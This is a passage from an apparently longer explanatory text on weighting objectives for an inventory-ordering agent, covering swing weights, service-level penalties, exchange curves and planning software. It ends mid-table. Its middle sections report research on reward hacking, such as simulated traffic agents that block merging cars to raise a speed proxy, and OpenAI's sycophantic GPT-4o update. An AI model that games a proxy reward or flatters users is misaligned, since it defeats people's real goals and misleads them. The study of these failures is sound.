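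A reward's spread can also change as the model learns, which changes the effective weights. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) deals with this by calculating each reward's average and standard deviation once, from a fixed reference set, and using those figures throughout training. An ordering agent could do the same with data from a fixed set of past weeks.

Even properly scaled weights may not produce the intended priorities. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that when one goal is much easier than the others, a model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights. They addressed this by giving the reward for the easy goal only after the model had reached a threshold on the hard one. An exact optimiser with the same objective wouldn't have this problem, so when a trained policy neglects a goal, its designers should check whether it has learned badly before they raise the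 weight.

### Swing weights

Goals without prices can still have meaningful weights if people compare specific changes. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much gain on one objective is needed to make up for a loss on another. "Service is three times as important as cost" is not a trade-off in this sense because it doesn't specify amounts of service or cost.

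Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* put the question in terms of improvements. Decision-makers imagine a plan at its worst level on every measure and say which one they would most like to move from worst to best. Weights based on such comparisons are called swing weights, and the procedure has four steps:

1. Write down the worst and best level of each measure among the plans under serious consideration.
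2. Choose the most valuable swing from worst to best, and give it 100 points.
3. Give every other swing points in proportion to its value.
4. Divide each score by the total, and apply the results to the rescaled measures.

The shop's stock target can range from 100 to 200. Raising it from 100 to 200 cuts shortages from 12 units a week to none, but raises the holding cost from $12 a week to $100. If the owner gives 100 points to eliminating the shortages and 80 to saving the $88 in holding cost, the weights are 0.56 for shortages and 0.44 for holding cost. The $88 saving is then worth 80% as much as avoiding 12 units of shortage, so avoiding each unit is worth about $9.20, and the resulting stock target is 139.

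Converting the answer back into a price is a useful check. The owner may not know whether 0.56 is reasonable, but can judge whether sparing one customer a week's wait is worth $9.20.

When the ranges change, the weights have to change too. If the comparison runs from a target of 0 to 200, the shortage swing becomes 100 units, worth $920 at the owner's price. The $100 saving in holding cost should then get 11 points. If the owner gives that saving 80 points again, the implied penalty falls to $1.25 and the target to 104.

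People often give the same weights even when the range of outcomes changes. Fischer (1995) found this in two experiments where people rated the importance of attributes directly. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) tested two methods and found that people adjusted for range less than the theory requires under both. An interviewer can reduce this error by keeping the ranges fixed, showing them beside every question, and repeating the exercise with different ranges to see whether the implied price stays the same.

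Pricing is the best of these methods where good cost data exist, because it is the easiest to check. Swing weights suit goals that people care about but can't price. Rescaling makes numbers comparable in size, but someone still has to decide how much each goal matters.

### From a service target to a penalty

Managers who can't price a shortage can often name the cycle service level they want. Call it α. Setting the rule p / (p + h) equal to α and rearranging gives

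p = h × α / (1 − α).

At a holding cost of $1 a week, a 95% target corresponds to a penalty of $19, and a 98% target to $49. For the refrigerated product, which costs $4 a week to hold, a 95% target corresponds to $76. A manager who sets 95% for both products treats a customer's wait for the refrigerated one as four times as costly. That may be right for medicines, but it is odd for soft drinks.

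The conversion also works when a warehouse supplies the shop. *Multiechelon Production/Inventory Systems* (Van Houtum, 2006) shows that under the best policy for such a chain, the shop's chance of not running out equals the same ratio, with h as the full cost of holding a unit there. If the goods come in whole units, the chance is at least that high.

A fill-rate target has no such simple formula, but an engineer can find the matching penalty by trial. Suppose the shop wants a fill rate of 98%. A penalty of $4 gives 96.7%, which is too low, and $9 gives 98.6%, which is higher than necessary. The midpoint, $6.50, gives 97.98%, and a little more trial leads to a penalty of $6.55 and a stock target of 133.

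Zijm (1992), in *Hierarchical production planning and multi-echelon inventory management*, recommended this search for chains of stockpoints, in work motivated by a planning system at Philips Electronics. Finding the best targets for a given penalty took a few seconds to a few minutes on a personal computer of the time.

### Why the two kinds of model correspond

Van Houtum and Zijm (2000), in *On the relationship between cost and service models for general inventory systems*, matched different types of penalty with equivalent measures of service. They showed how to use the best policies of a cost-only model to find the best policy for a service target. Their results cover fairly general systems with one or several stages.

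Suppose a policy minimises holding cost plus p times average shortage, and its average shortage equals the target. Then it has the lowest holding cost of any policy that meets the target. Any other policy that meets the target has the same average shortage or less, so if its holding cost were lower, its total cost would be lower too. That is impossible because the first policy has the lowest total cost.

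The search works only if some penalty produces the required service level. Van Houtum lists the properties this requires in a supply chain with a penalty for each backordered unit at the end of each period. The service level never falls as the penalty rises, approaches 100% as the penalty grows without limit, and rises without jumps if the demand distribution has no gaps.

A gap in the range of possible demand can make a service target unreachable by adjusting the penalty alone. For example, a product's weekly demand might always be either 50 or 150 units, with equal probability. At a holding cost of $1, any penalty below $1 makes 50 the best stock target, with a fill rate of 50%, while any penalty above $1 makes it 150, with a fill rate of 100%. A fill rate of 90% needs a stock target of 130, but no penalty makes 130 the single best target. At a penalty of exactly $1, every stock target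 from 50 to 150 costs the same.

The type of penalty must also match the service measure. A charge for each unit waiting in each period corresponds to a target for the average backlog, which van Houtum calls the modified fill rate. In the weekly shop this equals the ordinary fill rate, because each Monday's delivery clears the backlog. A fixed charge for each period with a shortage, regardless of the shortage's size, corresponds to a target for the chance of not running out.

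With a single product and a single stock target, the distinction hardly matters, because raising the target improves every measure of service. It matters more in a chain, because with charges of other types, including those that correspond to the ordinary fill rate, the cost functions lose the convexity that van Houtum's proof relies on. Ordering up to fixed targets may then no longer be the best policy, though he notes that it may still make sense to keep that kind of policy and find the best targets for it.

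The correspondence can also fail when every period must reach a minimum service level. *Inventory models with minimal service level constraints* (2001) finds that a shortage cost with the same effect does not generally exist in this case, and that above a critical service level, the best policy no longer depends on the costs. A manager who wants 95% service every week, including the busiest, should therefore state that target as a limit instead of looking for an equivalent penalty.

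### The penalty as a shadow price

A firm that sets a service target also sets a price on shortages, even if nobody has calculated it. Economists call this a shadow price, the extra cost of tightening a requirement slightly. Per unit of shortage avoided, it equals the shortage penalty that matches the target, which is $9 at the shop's 90% cycle service level.

The shadow price of the percentage itself takes one more step. Raising the chance of not running out by a small amount requires extra stock equal to that amount divided by f(S), the height of the demand curve at the target. Each extra unit of stock adds F(S) units of leftovers on average, so the cost of the increase is h × F(S) / f(S) times its size. The results for the shop are:

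| Cycle service level | Shadow price of one unit short | Weekly cost of another 0.1 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $4 | $0.09 |
| 90% | $9 | $0.15 |
| 95% | $19 | $0.28 |
| 99% | $99 | $1.11 |

At 90%, the last column works out at $154 for each week with a shortage, the same charge as in the earlier example.

Managers can use these figures to question a target. If the shop sells the product for $20 and sets a 99% service level, it is treating a customer's wait as a $99 cost, nearly five times the price of the item. There may be a good reason for this, for example if the customers are hospitals. If nobody can give one, the target is probably too high.

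### Exchange curves

Managers who know neither the cost of a shortage nor the service level they want can choose a plan from an exchange curve, which plots total stock against total shortage. To draw the curve, the analyst picks a shortage penalty, calculates the best stock target for every product, and adds up the stock and the shortages. Repeating this for many penalties gives the other points. Each point is an efficient plan, meaning that neither total can be reduced without increasing the other.

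For the ordinary and refrigerated products together, four penalties give these points:

| Penalty for each unit short | Weekly holding cost | Units short per week | Extra cost per unit avoided since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $77 | 15.3 | |
| $9 | $124 | 7.3 | $6 |
| $19 | $174 | 3.4 | $13 |
| $99 | $284 | 0.6 | $38 |

A manager might pay $50 more a week to move from the second row to the third, but refuse to pay another $110 to reach the fourth. This suggests a penalty between $13 and $38. More rows in that part of the curve would narrow the range, and the manager never has to say in the abstract what a shortage costs.

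The curve can also show waste in the current plan. Suppose the shop gives both products a cycle service level of 90%. It pays $199 a week in holding costs and is short 2.8 units. A plan on the curve has the same shortage for about $186 because it holds more of the ordinary product and less of the refrigerated one. But this counts as a saving only if a customer's wait matters equally for both products. If a wait for the refrigerated product is four times as harmful, the current plan is already efficient, and the analyst should plot the weighted shortage instead.

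Heuts and Bronckers (1988) built a reordering method on similar reasoning in *A modified coordinated reorder procedure under aggregate investment and service constraints*. Managers work with totals for investment and service, and the method needs no information about marginal costs. StockIQ's planning software includes an exchange curve, which plots service level against the inventory investment it requires. Users open the curve from a safety-stock figure and can simulate a different lead time or forecast error, which shifts the whole curve.

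### Weights in commercial planning software

Many users see weights only as settings on a screen. IBM's *Optimization objectives* describes these settings in Sterling Intelligent Promising, a program that chooses where to fulfil each customer's order from. Each goal has a weight from 0%, which turns it off, to 100%. The program multiplies each cost, such as shipping, processing or stockout avoidance, by its weight and adds up the results. It then subtracts the weighted markdown term, so a larger markdown term makes an option more attractive.

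IBM calls the result "balanced" when all the weights are equal. Suppose an order costs $6 to ship from a warehouse and $9 from a store, and the program adds a stockout-avoidance cost of $5 for the warehouse and $1 for the store. With both weights at 100%, the store has the lower total, $10 against $11. The store's total is also lower with both weights at 40%, because only the ratio of the weights matters. If the user lowers only the stockout-avoidance weight to 50%, the warehouse has the lower total, $8.50 against $9.50.

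A weight of 50% therefore counts each dollar of a cost as 50 cents. This is easy to interpret for shipping, which has a real price. For stockout avoidance or transit time, the meaning depends on how the software converted a risk or a delay into a cost, which the slider does not show. A high weight also does not guarantee priority. If two options differ by 20 cents on a goal weighted at 100% and by $3 on a goal weighted at 20%, the second goal determines the choice, because its weighted difference is 60 cents.

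Users of Oracle's Advanced Supply Chain Planning software can set weights on three objectives: inventory turns, profit and on-time delivery. They can also set penalty factors for late demand and for exceeding the capacity of materials, transport or resources. The inventory-turns objective takes lateness penalties into account, so lateness still counts even when a user puts all the weight on turns.

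Users can set the lateness factor for an individual demand, an item, an organisation, a plan or the whole site. If one level is blank, the software checks the next. An item with no factor of its own may therefore take the one set for its organisation, and changing that default would also change the item's priority.

Oracle warns users not to confuse penalty factors with penalty costs. The penalty cost of late demand is the factor multiplied by the list price, so with a factor of 0.5, a $200 pump carries a penalty of $100 and a $10 seal a penalty of $5. If a machine stops when either part is missing, the seal needs a factor of 10 to get the same protection as the pump. A price rise also increases the penalty, even if the factor stays the same.

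A user who knows the factors and prices can work out how heavily the software penalises one late order relative to another. The service level is much harder to predict because it also depends on holding costs, capacity and the other weights, so setting on-time delivery to 80% does not mean that 80% of orders will arrive on time. Oracle suggests comparing the performance indicators of plans run with different objective weights. A planner who does this for several settings can draw an exchange curve for the company's network.

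## What happens when a weight is wrong

Every weight is partly a guess, and the person who approves it needs to know how much a bad guess would cost. Suppose the weekly shop's true shortage penalty is $9, but someone gives the agent a different figure. The agent picks the stock target that would be best if that figure were right, but the shop's actual cost depends on the $9 penalty.

| Penalty given to the agent | Stock target | True weekly cost | Extra cost | Agent's own score |
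|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 100 | $119.68 | 127% | $23.94 |
| $4 | 125 | $58.74 | 12% | $41.99 |
| $9 | 138 | $52.65 | none | $52.65 |
| $19 | 149 | $55.61 | 6% | $61.88 |
| $99 | 170 | $70.81 | 34% | $79.96 |

### The cost of a wrong shortage penalty

A small error in the penalty costs the shop little. Setting it at $10 instead of $9 loses about 7 cents a week. At the best stock target, one more unit costs as much as it saves, so a target a few units too high or too low hardly changes the total cost. Further away, the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from the best target.

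Setting the penalty too low raises costs more than setting it too high. Half the true penalty adds 8% to the weekly cost, while double adds 5%. A ninth of the true penalty adds 127%, while nine times the true penalty adds 31%. This is because a surplus unit costs at most $1 a week to hold, whereas a missing unit can cost up to $9. An owner unsure which of two penalties to use should therefore lean towards the higher one, unless the product costs more to hold than to run out of.

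The agent's own score does not show that the weight is wrong. With a penalty of $1, the agent reports a weekly cost of $23.94, less than half of what it reports with the correct penalty. A manager who compared the two reports would choose the wrong objective, because plans are only comparable when they are scored with the same weights.

Unit errors do far more damage than poor judgement. Entering the yearly holding cost as a weekly one costs the shop about $306 a week, nearly six times the best cost. The equal-weights formula costs about $630 a week.

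The damage from one wrong weight also has a general limit. Suppose every term in the objective is a penalty, and the agent always finds the plan with the lowest total penalty under its weights. If one weight is double what it should be, each plan's calculated total lies between its true total and twice its true total. The chosen plan has the lowest calculated total, so its true total can't exceed twice that of the best plan. The same argument works for any factor, and for weights that are too low.

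The limit is loose, since doubling the shop's penalty raises the true cost by only 5%. There is no limit when a weight is zero, because then no factor connects the score to the true cost. The limit also does not cover a wrong measure, an objective that mixes gains with costs, or an agent that learns imperfectly.

### Nine faulty rewards in four simulators

The shop's agent can only raise or lower one number, but a trained policy can choose among many kinds of behaviour, including some its designer never considered. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports early experiments on how such policies respond to faulty objectives.

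The experiments used four simulators. In the first, the policy sets the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In the second, it tightens, loosens or keeps social-distancing rules during a COVID-19 epidemic in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the third, it gives insulin every five minutes to a patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies along a river and shoots enemies.

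The researchers wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for these simulators and sorted them into three kinds. In misweighting, the goals are right but the weights are wrong. In an ontological fault, the concept is wrong, so the proxy uses a different measure for what people care about. In a fault of scope, the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time.

They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. They then repeated this with neural networks of different sizes, varying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

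| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell in larger agents | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Wrong concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Wrong scope | Yes | Yes |
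| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Wrong concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Wrong concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of treatment cost | Wrong concept | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward as agents grew, but only one of the four misweightings did. This fits the stock example, where a moderately wrong weight does little harm. But it is weak evidence that misweighting is the milder fault, because there were only four cases and the result surely depends on how wrong each weight was.

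The Riverraid misweighting was also more harmful than the table suggests. Larger networks did no damage, but longer training did. The proxy and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward fell while the proxy kept rising. A team that stopped checking after the early gains would have missed the harm.

More precise control can have a similar effect. In one traffic experiment, Pan and colleagues rounded the policy's chosen acceleration to coarser or finer steps. Finer steps left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward.

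Whether the insulin result counts as harm depends on whose objective is the true one. The larger agents reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The researchers priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit saves as much as about 4,200 extra units cost. At those prices, the larger agents' treatment was more expensive, which matters to a patient who struggles to pay. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) used the same simulator with cost as the faulty proxy and health as the true goal.

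### Abrupt changes of behaviour

In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. Pan and colleagues call these drops phase transitions, and they found that the policy had usually switched to a different kind of behaviour.

The clearest case is a highway where cars join from a ramp. The true objective includes keeping the average commute short, but the proxy rewards a high average speed instead. Policies with small networks merged their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other drivers slightly. Policies with large networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the cars already on the highway, which far outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to slow down. But the average commute became much longer because the people on the ramp were stuck.

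Raising the average speed can make the average travel time worse. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, and each has 10 kilometres to go. If the car on the ramp merges, all ten travel at 50 kilometres an hour and arrive in 12 minutes. If it stays there, the other nine travel at 60 and arrive two minutes sooner. The average speed over the ten cars rises to 54, even though one of them never arrives. A warehouse agent scored on the average delivery time of completed orders could similarly improve its score by never completing the slow ones.

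In the epidemic simulator, the larger policy imposed restrictions much earlier than the smaller one. It did well on the two goals in its reward, with fewer people in intensive care and lower average restrictions. The true reward also included political cost, which was high because the strict rules came while few people were visibly ill.

These jumps make it less reliable to test an ordering agent by trying a small version first. If the larger version behaves in a qualitatively different way, the small one's good record is weak evidence of how the larger one will perform. Pan and colleagues also tried detectors that compare a new policy with a trusted one, but no single detector worked well on every fault.

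### Why correlation gives little protection

Pan and colleagues found that some proxies did harm even though they correlated strongly with the true objective. They measured the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over 30 runs of a policy, once very early in training and once when its proxy reward was highest. In most cases the correlation was strongly positive, and it stayed high after training, although lower than before.

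The highway-merging case was the exception, with a negative correlation, and it was among the worst. Some of the most highly correlated pairs caused no trouble. A low correlation is therefore a useful warning, but highly correlated pairs can still cause trouble.

In the stock example, suppose the shop has always kept too much stock, with targets between 140 and 200. Over that range, lowering the target reduces the cost whether the shortage penalty is $1 or $9, so the two objectives rank every past plan in the same order. An agent with the $1 penalty starts from a target of 170 and gradually lowers it. The true cost falls from $70.81 to $52.65 at a target of 138, then rises to $119.68 at a target of 100, while the agent's own score keeps improving. The shop's records contained no sign of this because it had never tried targets below 140.

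*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by comparison with a reference policy, such as the ordering rule already in use. An agent is reward hacking if it optimises a proxy that correlates positively with the true reward in the situations the reference policy normally encounters, but ends up with a lower true reward than that policy. The correlation is measured only in those situations. By this definition, the move from 170 to 138 is an improvement and the further move to 100 is reward hacking.

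### What stronger optimisation exposes

Recent theoretical work by Marklund and colleagues extends the argument to very capable agents. They compare two agents that know nothing about what people want. One acts at random and usually does little harm because it achieves little. The other is highly capable and pursues a randomly chosen objective, which makes it much more dangerous.

One argument uses the example of a humanoid robot, which falls over and lies there when controlled by an untrained neural network. A superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary score computed from its camera images would instead rearrange its surroundings to raise that score, probably into something useless to people. The argument rests on a mathematical model and does not give a size at which an ordinary ordering agent becomes unsafe.

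In *GDPO*, Liu and colleagues describe a more immediate problem, found in experiments with language models. Suppose a model earns one point for a correct answer and one for keeping it short, and the program compares two answers at a time. GRPO divides by the spread of scores within each pair, so if one answer scores zero, the other gets the same credit whether it meets one goal or both.

In a mathematics task, the GRPO-trained model's correctness score began to fall after about 400 training steps. Scaling each reward separately before adding them preserved the difference between one point and two, and correctness kept improving. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, separate scaling raised accuracy by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another.

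Unequal reward scales harm some models more than others, so a faulty objective that does little damage to one model may still fail badly with another. In the translation experiment by Ichihara and colleagues, the worst-performing model's average readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. Two other models, trained with the same rewards and method, also lost some accuracy, but a language model judging the results rated their translations above those of the untrained versions 66% and 53% of the time.

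### Remedies tested on faulty rewards

One remedy is to keep the agent close to behaviour that people already trust. *Correlated Proxies* does this by training the agent to maximise

average proxy reward − λ × √χ².

Here χ² measures how much the agent differs from the reference policy in how often it meets each situation and takes each action there. It is zero when the two behave identically, and it grows quickly when the agent spends time in situations that the reference policy rarely reaches. The factor λ is σ√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between proxy and true reward and σ is the proxy's standard deviation, both under the reference policy, so the penalty is zero when the correlation is perfect. In tests that included Pan and colleagues' simulators, agents trained with this penalty earned a higher true reward in every environment than agents trained with the more usual one, which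 compares only the actions chosen.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, plan for the worst case instead. Their agent maximises its reward under the least favourable true objective that still has correlation r with the proxy. If the proxy is rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the true reward improves on the reference policy by at least

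r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²),

where m is the agent's average proxy reward and the improvement is in standard deviations of the true reward. For an agent with m = 1 and χ² = 2, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees an improvement of 0.46. At a correlation of 0.3 the formula gives −0.65, so the same apparent success might hide a serious loss. The guarantee holds only if the agent stays within situations that the reference policy also visits.

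In tests on five environments, this method did better in the worst case than the method from *Correlated Proxies*, and about as well on the true reward. But it requires a value for r, which nobody knows when the true reward is hidden, and Liu, Sun and Zheng found no principled way to choose one. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

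A version for rewards made of weighted measures also reports the weights that would hurt the policy most. A manager could use these to decide which weight to check first. But this version lost some of its advantage when the true reward contained measures absent from its training.

The shop can use worst-case reasoning without these methods. Suppose the owner knows only that the true penalty is between $4 and $19. If the agent plans with $9, the shop's costs are about 8% higher than necessary at either end of the range. They are 49% higher if the agent plans with $4 when the true penalty is $19, and 25% higher if it plans with $19 when the true penalty is $4.

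Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repair the proxy instead of restraining the agent. They train an agent on the proxy, then collect preferences between pairs of runs by that agent and a reference policy. From these preferences they learn a correction to the reward, which mostly lowers it where the proxy set it too high, and they train the agent again. On Pan and colleagues' traffic, epidemic and insulin simulators and a small tomato-watering game, the method matched or beat every alternative within the number of comparisons allowed. One alternative, keeping the agent close to the reference policy, works poorly when that policy is weak.

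The answers in these tests came from the true reward function, with some random errors, and real people may answer less consistently. The repaired reward also still had a fault in the insulin simulator, where agents' results eventually got worse with longer training. In the traffic and epidemic simulators, agents that trained for longer did as well or better.

A fourth approach is to discount rewards that look unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) trains several estimators of an action's value and collects several ratings of it. The agent reduces the reward where the estimators or the ratings disagree. In grid-based games and simulated robot control, this cut reward-hacking incidents by up to 93.6%. The ratings came from simulated people, and the method assumes that errors are largest where disagreement is greatest. If someone types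 $1 instead of $9 for the shortage penalty, every estimator will learn from the same wrong number, and they may agree perfectly.

None of these tests settles what to do when the goals are right but a weight is wrong. The traffic proxy used by both Liu, Sun and Zheng and by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaces commute time with speed, the epidemic proxy omits political cost, and the insulin proxy confuses cost with health. If a weight is merely uncertain, recalculating the plan at several values takes less work and is easier to check.

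### Facebook's points for emoji reactions

Facebook's news feed is a kind of planning agent that scores posts and chooses which ones to show. In late 2017 the company prepared a new ranking formula that gave a reaction such as "love", "sad" or "angry" five times the weight of a "like". According to Nieman Lab (2021), which summarised reporting by The Washington Post, the company reasoned that a reaction took more effort than a like and so showed that the post had made a stronger emotional impression. On these signals alone, a post with 30 angry reactions would outscore one with 100 likes by 150 points to 100.

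A Facebook employee asked before the launch whether the new weight would favour controversial posts over agreeable ones. Colleagues replied that this was possible and that the company was working to avoid it. In 2019, the company's data scientists confirmed that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

In Pan and colleagues' terms, the formula had a wrong concept as well as a high weight, because it treated anger and affection as the same evidence that a post was worth showing. Facebook first reduced the weight of all reactions equally. By December 2019 each counted as four likes, and in January 2020 the company decided to lower the weights further but keep them equal, partly because staff were reluctant to judge one emotion against another.

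The company did not give the reactions separate weights until September 2020, when it set "angry" to zero, "wow", "sad" and "haha" to 1, and "love" and "care" to 2. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on the site did not change. If that finding is right, the old weight had produced an inefficient plan, because it lowered the quality of what users saw without increasing engagement.

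The public learned of this in October 2021 through documents disclosed by former employee Frances Haugen. Some coverage overstated the importance of the angry face. As Reason (2021) pointed out, "love" had the same extra weight and people used it far more, with 11 billion clicks a week against 429 million for the angry face. But a formula that promotes many pleasant posts can still spread harmful ones too widely.

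The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that Facebook's researchers also blamed the formula's heavy weight on reshared posts for making angry voices louder. The researchers wrote in internal memos that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

Facebook's method for demoting harmful posts also failed when a post's score was very high. When its software classified a post as harmful, it could halve the post's score, which was enough to move most posts far down the feed. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion still put them at the top. One employee wrote that it was a "scary thought" that "civic demotions" were not working.

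### GPT-4o and the added feedback signal

The problem in OpenAI's case came to light in days rather than years. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

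OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to the balance of rewards in training. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes to memory and data freshness. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that separates the effect of each change.

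The account gives no weights, but made-up numbers show how changes that are harmless alone can combine badly. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point less than a frank one on the primary signal. If a new signal adds 0.6 points to the flattering answer, the frank answer still scores 0.4 points higher. A second change with the same effect is also harmless when tested alone. With both in place, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. According to OpenAI, each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

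Adding a reward can also dilute the existing ones, even if the new reward doesn't favour anything harmful. Ichihara and colleagues show that if a program scales several unrelated rewards to the same spread and adds them up, each reward's correlation with the training signal is 1 divided by the square root of the number of rewards. The correlation is 0.71 with two rewards and 0.5 with four. Adding a term to an objective therefore changes the influence of every other term, even if their weights stay the same.

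Before release, OpenAI's standard tests showed no problems with the new model, and people in a small trial seemed to like it. The trial was unlikely to reveal the fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that OpenAI had added to training. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because the trial users had responded well.

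OpenAI staff monitored early use and feedback over the weekend after the release, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when trial results look good.

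## Using limits and priorities instead of a weighted sum

Some efficient plans are out of reach of a weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose the shop has to sign one of three supply contracts for the coming year, with these expected costs in thousands of dollars:

| Contract | Holding cost | Shortage cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 |
| B | 60 | 60 |
| C | 100 | 10 |

Switching between any two contracts lowers one cost and raises the other, so all three are efficient. Now give holding cost a weight of w and shortage cost a weight of 1 − w, and let the agent pick the lowest total:

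| Weight on holding | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82 | 60 | 28 | C |
| 0.4 | 64 | 60 | 46 | C |
| 0.5 | 55 | 60 | 55 | A or C |
| 0.6 | 46 | 60 | 64 | A |
| 0.8 | 28 | 60 | 82 | A |

The weighted sum never selects B, because lower scores are better and B always scores 60, while the better of A and C never scores above 55. When the weight on holding falls below one half, the choice switches from A to C and the holding cost rises from $10,000 to $100,000. Someone tuning the weight by trial would see no change for a long time, then a complete reversal, and would never find B.

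If only total money mattered, this would be no loss, since B costs $120,000 and the others cost $110,000 each. But the bank may refuse to finance more than $80,000 of holding cost, and a major customer may leave if shortages get as bad as they are under A. In that case B is the only contract the owner can accept, and no pair of weights will lead to its selection.

### When weights are enough

In *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026) give the condition that rules this out. It concerns the region made up of every pair of costs that some plan achieves, plus every pair that is worse on one cost and no better on the other. If this region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, then every efficient plan is the best one for some set of weights. The contracts fail this condition.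 The midpoint between A and C is (55, 55), and it lies outside the region because no contract costs 55 or less on both counts.

The region is convex if the possible decisions form a convex set and each cost is a convex function of the decision. The weekly shop meets both conditions. Its stock target can take any value, and each extra unit of stock adds at least as much leftover stock as the previous unit and prevents at most as much shortage. Weights can therefore reach every efficient target.

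The contracts would also pass if the shop could split its business between them. With half its products under A and half under C, it would average about 55 on each count, which beats B on both. B is worth choosing only because the choice is all or nothing, as it is when a firm opens a warehouse or sends a full lorry.

De Weer and colleagues found that efficient designs for mechanical structures fell into several separate families. The resulting curve had gaps and inward bends, and weighted sums could leave parts of it empty while crowding designs together elsewhere. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns that weighted sums tend to produce extreme plans, which makes them risky when nobody knows the curve's shape in advance.

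### A limit on one goal

The simplest alternative is to minimise one objective and set a limit on the other. If the agent minimises holding cost and shortage may not exceed 70, the limit rules out A, and the agent picks B because it has a lower holding cost than C.

| Limit on shortage cost | Choice |
|---|---|
| 100 or more | A |
| From 60 up to 100 | B |
| From 10 up to 60 | C |
| Below 10 | None |

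With limits, a designer can reach every efficient plan, whether or not the region is convex. To get a particular plan, the designer sets the limits equal to that plan's costs.

The most serious failure, shown in the last row of the table, is that the optimiser returns nothing if no plan meets the limit. This is most likely during a supplier's strike or a surge in demand, when the shop most needs an order. A common fix is to let the agent exceed the limit at a steep charge. With a limit of 5 and a charge of $10 for every dollar above it, the optimiser returns C, which has the lowest total.

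The charge also makes the effect of the limit less abrupt near 60. Under a hard limit of 59, the agent must choose C, which adds 40 to the holding cost to remove an excess of 1. With the charge, it keeps B and incurs a charge of 10 for the excess.

A limit can also be too loose. At 150 it excludes nothing, so the agent picks A, just as it would if it ignored shortages. Even a well-placed limit gives the agent no reason to do better than the limit. Suppose a fourth contract, D, had a holding cost of 61 and a shortage cost of 20. With the limit at 70, the agent would still choose B, because B's holding cost is 1 lower, even though its shortage cost is 40 higher. If two plans tie on the main cost, the agent may even return the one with more shortage. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes the usual remedy for ties, which is to add a very small multiple of the other costs to the one being minimised.

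### Strict priority

Under a strict priority (lexicographic) order, the agent finds the best achievable value of the most important goal, then uses the next goal only to choose among plans that achieve that value. The agent picks C if shortage comes first and A if holding comes first, so it doesn't pick B under either order.

This rule needs no weights, always selects a plan if one exists, and never accepts a loss on a higher goal in exchange for a gain on a lower one. That last property is also its weakness, because if D were available, an agent that put shortage first would still choose C and pay 39 more in holding cost to save 10 in shortage.

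Strict priorities can work very badly for continuous choices, such as how much stock a shop orders each week. The lower-priority goal affects the decision only when several plans tie on the higher one, which rarely happens here. Every extra unit of stock slightly reduces the expected shortage, so an agent that prioritises avoiding shortages fills the stockroom. If it prioritises minimising holding cost instead, it orders almost nothing.

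Ceyhan works at the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, whose software assigns orders to couriers under either weights or priorities. He reran it on a past situation with 449 orders and 284 couriers. These are total minutes over all orders:

| Rule | Pickup delay | Delivery delay | Travel to pickups |
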